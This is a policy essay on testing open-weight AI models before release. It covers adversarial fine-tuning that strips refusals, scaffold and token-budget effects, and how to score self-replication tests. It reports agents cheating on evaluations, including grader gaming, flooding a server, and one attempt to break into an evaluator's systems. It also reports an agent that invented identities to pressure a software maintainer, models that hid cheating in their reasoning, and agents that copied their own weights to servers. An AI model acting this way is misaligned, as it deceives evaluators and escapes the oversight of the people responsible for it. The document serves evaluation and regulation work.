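The main closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. The open-weight baselines in biology were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst-case capabilities of these three models because they did not adversarially fine-tune them. This error exaggerates gpt-oss's advance over other open-weight models, which is the safer direction for a release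 decision.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss was strong on written questions but fell short of the expert baseline at debugging laboratory instructions. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, it performed on average about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Most of its improvement came from removing refusals and using the browser.

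The cyber training barely improved performance. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. When given a browser, the trained model didn't try to use it 74% of the time. It mostly failed because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

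OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. That second conclusion depended partly on timing, because Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were both competitive with the modified gpt-oss, came out during the study, after SecureBio had done its analysis.

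### How far to trust the result

OpenAI had advantages that few attackers have, including its own training software, in-house data and access to experts. In other respects, it may have done less than a determined attacker would. Wallace and colleagues write that their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers gave their agents simple tools and did not restore the documents about dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study is a serious attempt at the worst case, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what a modified model could do.

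METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and outsiders had no say on whether to release the weights. OpenAI received 22 recommendations in total from its outside reviewers and acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data on debugging laboratory instructions and reported refusals more fully.

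METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR also pointed out that o3, which was close to "High", had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of debugging laboratory instructions, so a model's classification could depend heavily on that one test. Outsiders can check that the modified gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they can't check how far it was from OpenAI's threshold. A legal rule would have to require that the threshold be published before the test, or at least deposited with someone independent.

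The weak cyber result is also a poor guide to other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, which limited how much a little more training could help. A year later, the jump in hacking skill from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came entirely from further training. Z.ai has more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but its result shows that later training can add a lot in cybersecurity.

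### What a replication study would need

OpenAI did not test whether fine-tuning could make gpt-oss replicate itself. It also left out AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework, because its researchers thought the model was nowhere near "High" and that a little more training was unlikely to improve its abilities as an agent much. That was reasonable for gpt-oss in 2025. Since then, unmodified open-weight models have broken into prepared servers and started working copies of themselves, so developers can no longer skip this testing for those reasons.

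An equivalent study would begin by removing refusals, which caused some of the failures in RepliBench. The testers would then train the model on the parts of replication it does badly, such as setting up a copy on an unfamiliar machine and keeping it running. The gpt-oss results suggest they should also work on general weaknesses like poor time management, since these caused most of the failures in cybersecurity.

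The final test would need machines, software and security flaws that did not appear in the model's training. Otherwise the model might score well by memorising one network. OpenAI similarly kept the professional puzzles out of its training set and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The study should include the smaller models in a family. OpenAI concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it was the more capable of the two models it released, but the most capable model may not be the one that replicates most widely. gpt-oss-120b needs a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes, and its files are about a fifth of the size. If the small model succeeds half as often but can run on ten times as many machines, it is the greater worry. The testers should also try a compressed version of the large model, because other people can compress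 it to fit on cheaper hardware.

For comparison, the testers would run the original model, a strong closed model and the best open-weight models already available. Ideally they would fine-tune those open-weight models in the same way, which OpenAI did not have the capacity to do.

Such a study would also produce a model trained to spread, so running the study would be more dangerous than running a written biology test. The testers would have to keep every machine on a sealed network and guard or destroy the modified weights afterwards. OpenAI did not publish its modified models and described its training only in general terms. A law that requires this kind of test should specify who may hold the resulting weights and for how long.

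### What developers do now

Very few developers test the modified versions of their models that others could make. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and compare them with what developers did for 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

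As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. If a regulator required such tests now, nearly every developer would therefore have to start a new kind of testing with little shared practice to follow. Researchers have not yet agreed on which modifications to try, or on whether to measure the effort in training steps, computing power or money.

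A rule could limit the burden by testing in two stages. Every model above some general level of ability would first be tested with its refusals removed. Removing refusals costs little and accounted for much of the change in OpenAI's biology results. Only models that came near the cut-off would then need the expensive training. The margin that counts as "near" has to be wide, because a model that looks weak at the first stage may improve a lot at the second.

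### Nobody can test every modification

One objection is that a single team cannot try in a few weeks everything that the rest of the world might try over several years. Fine-tuning alone involves many choices of data, method and settings, and safeguards that withstand one combination can fail against another. People can also merge a model with others or edit it directly. Casper and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to try everything. Training methods will also improve after the release, while the published weights stay available.

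The objection is correct but limited. If a law required proof that nobody could ever make a model dangerous, no capable model would pass.

A law can set the narrower requirement that the model stay below the cut-off when people with stated resources try to modify it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the attacker by six attributes before the test begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers do something similar when they publish an analysis plan before a trial so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.

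OpenAI's description of its attacker covers technical skill, data and money, but sets no time limit. It also leaves out some plausible actors. METR notes that the study's assumptions don't cover a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, and that OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such cases. Such a start-up might have no bad intentions and far more expertise than a terrorist group.

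Suppose a rule specified a testing effort of five engineers, two subject experts, four months and $2 million of computing (all invented figures). A developer would know how much testing to pay for, and critics could argue that the figures were too low. The rule should state the computing budget in chip-hours or operations as well as dollars. If the price of computing halved every year, $500,000 would buy as much training two years after release as $2 million did at release.

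The testing budget need not match the richest government's. A state that can build an equally good model gains little from a release, so testing against its full resources would block releases without preventing much harm. The difficult cases lie between such a state and a lone criminal. Tse and colleagues warn that a well-resourced group can modify a model and republish it, so one expensive modification may serve thousands of people who could never have paid for it. A budget based on what a lone criminal can afford would therefore be too small.

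### Safeguards that last longer

Developers can also make dangerous modification harder, but developers of open-weight models have mostly not tried. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family among models released without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive further training.

The available safeguards against modification are weak. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last for only several hundred steps. "Unlearning", which aims to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, tends to hide the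 knowledge instead. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. A regulator should not relax a threshold because a developer reports that its safeguards are durable.

Filtering the training data works better than patching the model afterwards. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model never learns the material and light fine-tuning can't restore it. In studies that Tse and colleagues cite, filtered models resisted adversarial fine-tuning far more strongly than patched models, with no loss on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method by O'Brien and others that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

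But filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered dangerous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and cut some biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish, may explain why some attempts succeed and others fail.

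A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and others found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given the relevant textbook or paper. A team with enough data and computing power can also teach a model what its developer filtered out. Filtering increases the data and computing power needed to do this, which helps against an attacker with a limited budget.

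Filtering the training data probably offers much less protection against cyberattacks and replication. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and it is not yet known whether filtering can separate the two. Replication depends even more on ordinary skills, such as renting a server, moving large files and installing software. If a developer removed all of that from the training data, few programmers would want the model.

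A release rule doesn't need to give a developer separate credit for filtering. If testers fine-tune the model up to the stated budget and let it consult relevant documents, any protection from filtering will lower its score.

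## Fixing the scaffold, tools and running budget

After modifying the weights, testers must still choose the scaffold (the software that runs the model) and how long each attempt may last. These choices can determine whether the model passes. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data behind published research papers and asked them to reproduce the results. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. A regulator with a 70% cut-off would have blocked or cleared the same model depending on the scaffold.

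### What a scaffold contributes

The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes what other scaffolds add. METR's own scaffold, Triframe, uses one agent to advise on strategy before every action, several to propose actions and several more to rate the proposals, then takes only the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code can start extra agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code also come with much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

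A scaffold also manages memory and retries. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack on a network produces far more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI team of McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Their scaffold also let the model submit up to 999 further answers. Repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on the five benchmarks where they measured this.

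None of this changes the weights, but it changes what the model tries and how well it recovers from mistakes. Nadgir and colleagues' results show that the effect also depends on the model:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 94.9% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

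The models' reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting with Codex and CORE-Agent. It took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex. It often did so after giving up on the paper's code, and those answers were right only about half the time. But Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so a regulator couldn't have called the scaffold bad in general.

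### How far scores move

Other comparisons find smaller but still large effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. The largest difference between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it. The ReAct scaffold had different web tools from the other two, so planning doesn't explain the whole difference. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

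*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studied public submissions to SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software faults. For models submitted with at least two scaffolds, a model's best and worst scores typically differed by 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. The submitting teams also differed in skill and effort, so these differences can't all be attributed to the scaffold.

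METR found that changing the scaffold had almost no effect on a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. METR suggests that the commercial scaffolds had little advantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond.

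These findings are consistent with each other if most of the large gaps come from scaffolds that suit a model badly, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4. A well-made general scaffold may then elicit most of the capability that a specialised one would. But a tester doesn't know in advance which scaffold will suit a new model. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

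Adding more tasks to the test doesn't solve this. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) scored the reliability of rankings from 22 agent benchmarks on a scale of 0 to 1. Rankings of particular model-and-scaffold pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised these lower scores by less than 0.1. With open weights, the underlying model is what matters, because anyone who downloads it can choose another scaffold.

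### How much the running budget matters

McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold simple and raised the token budget. Raising it far above the usual level added about 12 points on very hard mathematics problems but 0.3 points on medical conversations. On AISI's 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A regulator who capped the test at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

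AISI also estimated time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a law blocked the release of models with a horizon above eight hours, the choice of test budget would determine whether these models could be released. The larger budget would also be cheap for an attacker to use. At GLM-5.2's estimated price of $46 per 100 million tokens, each attempt would cost about $23, compared with $1.15 for the smaller budget. AISI notes that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in its network attacks improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

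Defenders may gain less than attackers from extra spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored completed runs as if each had stopped at a lower budget. Success on an offensive benchmark rose with spending. On a defensive one, the most expensive runs did not necessarily score best, because agents often kept searching after they had missed the key evidence. Testing with a small budget could therefore underestimate a model's usefulness to attackers more than its usefulness to defenders.

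### What a rule must specify

A scaffold's name alone is too vague, because developers keep changing the software. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives the exact version used for one hacking benchmark, Claude Code 2.1.207. A rule should require at least that much detail, plus the instructions given to the model and an archived copy of the scaffold.

**Tools and internet access.** An agent with open internet access may look up the answers. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the web in three cases and o3 in one. Cutting off the internet prevents this but also removes software and documentation that a real attacker would have. As a compromise, Z.ai let the agent reach only a list of approved sites. A replication test needs a longer list, or simulated versions of the sites, because the agent has to find a machine and install software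 on it.

**Feedback.** The rule should state whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on a broad exam of expert knowledge added 25 points when the model received this feedback and 9 when it did not. Feedback is realistic for hacking and replication, where an agent can usually see whether it got in or whether the copy runs. It is less realistic for biology, where someone may have to do an experiment to find out.

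**Tokens or money per attempt.** A token limit needs to specify how tokens are counted, because an agent rereads much of its history at every step. AISI counts all of that reading. CAISI uses "weighted tokens", which are the sum of all output tokens, 23% of distinct input tokens, and 2% of all input tokens, including repeats. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are distinct, AISI would count 10.2 million tokens and CAISI would count 515,000. CAISI's limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench may therefore be less strict than it looks.

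Budgets stated in dollars can be similarly confusing. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports an early estimate of $12,500 for a 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI later priced attempts of that size at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The two figures are for different models, but the early estimate also charged every token at the output price.

A test's time limit should be long enough that runs rarely reach it before they use up their token budget, because someone attacking a company has no such deadline. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 17 were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer when its 45 minutes ran out.

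**Hardware and numerical precision.** A time limit means little unless the rule also fixes the hardware, because a model produces 180,000 tokens in an hour at 50 tokens a second and 720,000 at 200. Testers often compress a model's weights to save memory, which can reduce its ability. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format and checked for a loss of ability by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

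Elicitation requires someone to adapt the scaffold to the model, read the records of failed runs and fix whatever broke. METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less tuning for the others, according to Starace. In its comparison with Claude Code and Codex, METR found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. A rule could require a minimum number of engineer-weeks and a review of failed runs. It should also make testers tune the scaffold on practice tasks so they don't fit it to the real ones.

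### Three drafting choices

A regulator can prescribe these settings in three main ways.

A **fixed reference scaffold** gives every developer the same test. AISI similarly uses a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress in hacking. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are so high that it can't calculate time horizons. That is hardly a problem for a release decision, since a model that solves nearly everything is clearly above the cut-off.

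The size of the understatement also varies between models. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed budget understates their ability more. The regulator can't correct this by adding the same number of points to every score, because the effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. In Liu and colleagues' data, one scaffold beat another by 95 tasks out of 500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, and some other pairs of scaffolds switched order when the model changed. The regulator can tell that a reference scaffold has become outdated when outside testers keep getting higher scores, or when new models are still improving as the budget runs out.

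A rule that requires the **best publicly available scaffold on the test date** stays current as scaffolds improve. OpenAI's framework sets a similar rule for its own tests, calling for "the best presently-available scaffolds" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). But in Nadgir and colleagues' study, the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 was by far the worst for GPT-5.4. A tester would have to try several scaffolds and take the highest score, which multiplies the cost of testing.

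Public scaffolds can also inflate a score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across benchmarks, had to exclude one such scaffold because leaked data had invalidated its results. If a company changes its scaffold after a test, the test is difficult to reproduce, and two developers with equally capable models may face different tests a few months apart. The usual sign of this problem is that the same weights get different verdicts on different dates and nobody can rerun the earlier test.

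Under a **stated spending limit**, testers may use any scaffold, including one they write themselves, until they have used up a set amount of money, computing power and staff time. This comes closest to answering the real question of what someone with those resources could make the model do. It also fits a rule that already states the attacker's budget for retraining the model.

The weakness of fixing a budget is that the result still depends on the testers. A developer that wants to publish has little reason to spend the money well, and even an honest team may spend most of it on a poor idea. A low score could therefore mean a weak model or a weak team. If a second team with the same budget gets a much higher score, or a free public scaffold beats the one the testers built, that shows the first team was weak.

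That last comparison suggests a way to combine the three. The regulator could use a fixed scaffold to screen models and compare them over time. If a model scored near the cut-off, a team with a spending limit would test it further, and would have to try at least two or three current public scaffolds before building its own. The highest score from any scaffold would count, because a downloader would also use whichever worked best.

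### Why a clearance goes stale

A test reflects the scaffolds and prices available at the time, but people can go on using the weights with later scaffolds and at later prices. In Liu and colleagues' data, one team made three submissions that the leaderboard lists under the same scaffold and model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. A regulator with a cut-off of 50% would have cleared the model on the first result and blocked it on either of the others. The leaderboard's model labels often leave out version dates, so an update to the model may explain part of the rise.

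Running budgets also grow. The original scaffold for the mathematics problems that McFadyen and colleagues used allowed 100,000 tokens per problem. Testers later raised this to 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues used 10 million. As the price per token falls, small groups will be able to afford budgets that only a government laboratory can afford today.

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and provides for reassessment. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers repeat the full assessment of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Once the weights are public, a bad result on reassessment can only warn defenders and inform decisions about later models, so the first test has to allow for future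 improvements.

### Estimating the shortfall

Testers can start by checking whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They treat anything below 1 point as a plateau. Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 46% with 50 million. Dividing the 6-point difference by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives about 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the trend continued, the model would score about 66% with 500 million tokens.

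Scores may not keep rising as the running budget grows. AISI found that each doubling of the budget on its hacking tasks added roughly the same number of points, but MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off in every period it examined. Models trained with more computing power also scored higher at any running budget, so extra tokens can't fully make up for a weaker model. Even when scores level off, the model may not have reached its limit, because a different scaffold might make better use of the tokens.

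Another estimate comes from comparing low and high elicitation effort on the same model. Starace cites an earlier forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench with low effort and 62.2% with high effort. A regulator who saw only the low-effort score would have underestimated the model's performance on this benchmark by nearly half.

Testers can also count the tasks that at least one scaffold solved. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two runs had different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best of three scaffolds for each task would have raised its score to 100%. Some of that gain is luck, since a model is more likely to solve a task in three attempts than in one. To find out how much comes from using different scaffolds, testers would compare the result with the best of three attempts using a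 single scaffold.

Open weights allow a more direct measurement of how much scaffold improvements raise a model's score, because the model stays the same. A testing body could keep the weights of every model it clears and rerun the test each year with the latest scaffolds. The results would come too late to affect those releases, but any gains would show how large an allowance the next test needs for future scaffolds.

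## Defining what counts as success

When a run ends, the tester must decide whether the agent succeeded, based on the transcript, which records everything the agent did. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. On those same ten transcripts, the model would have met a threshold set at an average of 20 steps, but not one that required the complete attack in at least half the attempts.

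### Whole tasks and parts

Evaluators often test the parts of a task separately because the whole task is long, expensive or dangerous to run. An agent can't complete the whole task more often than it completes the hardest necessary part, so failing part of RepliBench is evidence that an agent can't replicate itself.

This only works if the part is necessary. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an early attempt by a researcher at ARC Evals (the group that became METR) to define a danger threshold, divides its tasks into "necessary" and "borderline" ones. Almost any agent that could replicate should manage the necessary tasks, such as installing a small model on a rented server. The borderline tasks are harder, such as building a booking website for a freelance client who pays about $2,000, and a capable agent might find a way around any one of them. The paper proposes that developers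 keep every model's success rate on the borderline tasks below a set level, for instance 50%.

Passing every part proves much less about whether an agent can complete the whole task. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of four parts 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the whole task in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs. If the failures all fall in the same runs, the figure is 80%, and if they never coincide, it is 20%. The true figure could be lower still, because a test of one part starts from a clean setup, while in a full run the agent's earlier mistakes carry over into later parts.

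A model's failure to complete a full task can also mislead. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. The result therefore provided little information about the model's skill with industrial systems. To address this, testers can start some extra runs beyond the obstacle and report them separately.

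### Partial credit and milestones

Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones in their replication experiment and counted a run as a success only if the copy answered a query. Their milestone tables show what would have happened if they had stopped earlier (refusals excluded):

| Success means that the agent… | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| copied the weights to the target | 19% | 56% | 86% |
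| started the software that runs the model | 19% | 33% | 70% |
| got an answer from the copy | 19% | 33% | 16% |

Opus 4.5 is far ahead under the first two definitions and last under the third. The ranking of these models would nearly reverse if a regulator's rule defined success as "produces a working copy" instead of "transfers its weights to another machine".

Milestones are still worth recording because they show how close a failed run came to succeeding. Air and colleagues report that when an agent failed late in the process, it was typically because its context window filled up or a transfer timed out, and seldom because it lacked the ability. Someone with the weights could fix either of the first two problems with a better scaffold.

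Combining milestones into a single score is riskier. *SOCK* gives a failed run up to half the credit of a successful one, then adjusts for speed, stealth and use of computing resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of its five tasks and scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five and scored 7.58, mainly because it was slow and used too many resources on two of them. That ranking is backwards for a release decision, where whether a model can copy itself matters more than how quickly it does so.

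Partial credit works better when somebody has checked what the points mean. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, on which anything below five lacks an essential component. It then had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory to check the scale, so a cut-off at five corresponds to a real difference in the instructions.

A release rule could use whole-task success as its trigger and treat a high milestone score as a reason to test further.

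### How much help to allow

Every test gives the agent some help. Air and colleagues gave the open-weight models the target's address and a second agent to do the copying, so that the first wouldn't run out of context. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, agents received a prepared cluster of machines with operating manuals and historical logs. Hints can greatly change a task. One AISI biology test has an easy version, which gives the model the database keys for the genetic sequences it needs, and a hard version, in which the model has to work out which sequences to look for.

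For an open-weight model, the tester should allow whatever help a malicious user could give once, at the start. That includes a first machine, an account in a real person's name and some money. Help that every new copy would need is different, because if a person has to repair each installation by hand, the number of copies can grow only as fast as that person works.

Testers need a separate rule for when a person repairs a stuck run. If the test equipment broke, the tester should fix it and start again. If the agent got itself stuck, the run counts as a failure, though the tester may free the agent and continue the run to see how it handles the later steps. Either way, the transcript should show who stepped in and what they did.

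### Real services or simulated ones

RepliBench simulates cloud providers and payment services where possible. An incident at AISI shows the risk of testing agents on the real internet. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with open internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access.

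A replication test with real services would carry a similar risk, and the agent would be trying to spread. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* suggests testing in the real world where that is safe and otherwise assuming conditions clearly more favourable to the agent than real ones. If the agent fails in an easy simulation, that is good evidence that it would fail in the real world, but success is weaker evidence that it would succeed there, as with AISI's undefended networks.

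But a simulation can also be harder than reality. A simulated world may contain only one cloud provider, while a real agent that one provider turns away can try hundreds of others. Models may also refuse a task when they notice that it is simulated, as some did in RepliBench. The written criterion should list the main differences from reality and whether each is likely to raise or lower the score.

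### How long a copy must last

The Fudan team required a copy to answer a greeting, and Air and colleagues required it to answer a query. Neither required the copy to keep running afterward. *SOCK* has levels for persistence. At the lowest, the copy stops when the program that started it stops. At a higher level, it keeps running in the background, and at a level above that, a scheduled task restarts it.

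A drafter can base the required survival time on how long a copy needs to produce a successor. If each attempt takes an hour, the average wait is about three hours at a 33% success rate and about 17 hours at 6%. Finding a target would add to both figures. Requiring the copy to still work after 24 hours and one restart of the machine would be a reasonable start, though the 24-hour figure is a judgement.

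For a run to count as a success, the copy should also have to do what the original did. When Air and colleagues required the new copy to launch its own attack, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6%), compared with 9 of 47 (19%) under the looser definition.

It is harder to decide whether a copy must pay for itself. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* requires an agent to earn more than it spends on upkeep and to leave its replicas with roughly the resources it started with. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B would therefore have to earn more than the $24–48 a day that its hardware costs. *SOCK* leaves out earning because it is so complicated to simulate. Requiring a copy to earn money would also miss a worm that runs on hijacked computers and has no hardware costs. It makes more sense to count a copy if it either covers its costs or takes over a machine without paying.

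### Scores that are too high

Some graders pass agents that have done nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service test that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Of the ten benchmarks assessed in the paper, seven had flaws in the grading and seven had flaws in the tasks.

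Capable agents also find shortcuts by themselves. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for cases where a model had exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how its designers had built it. Some models looked up the answer, which they call solution contamination. Others satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task, which they call grader gaming. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular known software flaw, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of transcripts. CAISI describes one in which GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. On the other two benchmarks, the rates were between 0.1% and 0.3%. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

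AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that all five models tested tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. Asking the model is no substitute for reading the transcript, because when AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

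A high rate of cheating can make a score meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. If the law had set a cut-off of 40 hours, whether the model exceeded it would have depended on how cheating was counted.

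METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring programming skill but can be wrong for a dangerous capability. Breaking into the grading server, unlike looking up a published solution, is evidence that a model can hack. During one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. A release rule should require testers to close the loophole and repeat the run, and a person to judge whether the shortcut itself demonstrated the capability.

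AI graders also make errors. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds that they wrongly accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. They were also worse at telling success from failure when the agent was stronger. If a model actually succeeds 20% of the time, and the grader accepts every success and a quarter of the failures, the reported score is 40%.

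### Scores that are too low

A release rule should guard more against scores that are too low than scores that are too high, because a developer can appeal an inflated score but cannot recall published weights.

Broken tasks are a common reason that scores understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. A model that solved every problem except the faulty ones would score about 84%, so a regulator with an 85% cut-off might never have flagged a model.

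The same audit found leaked answers, which push scores up. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best models score 80.3%, so they must be passing some of the broken tasks.

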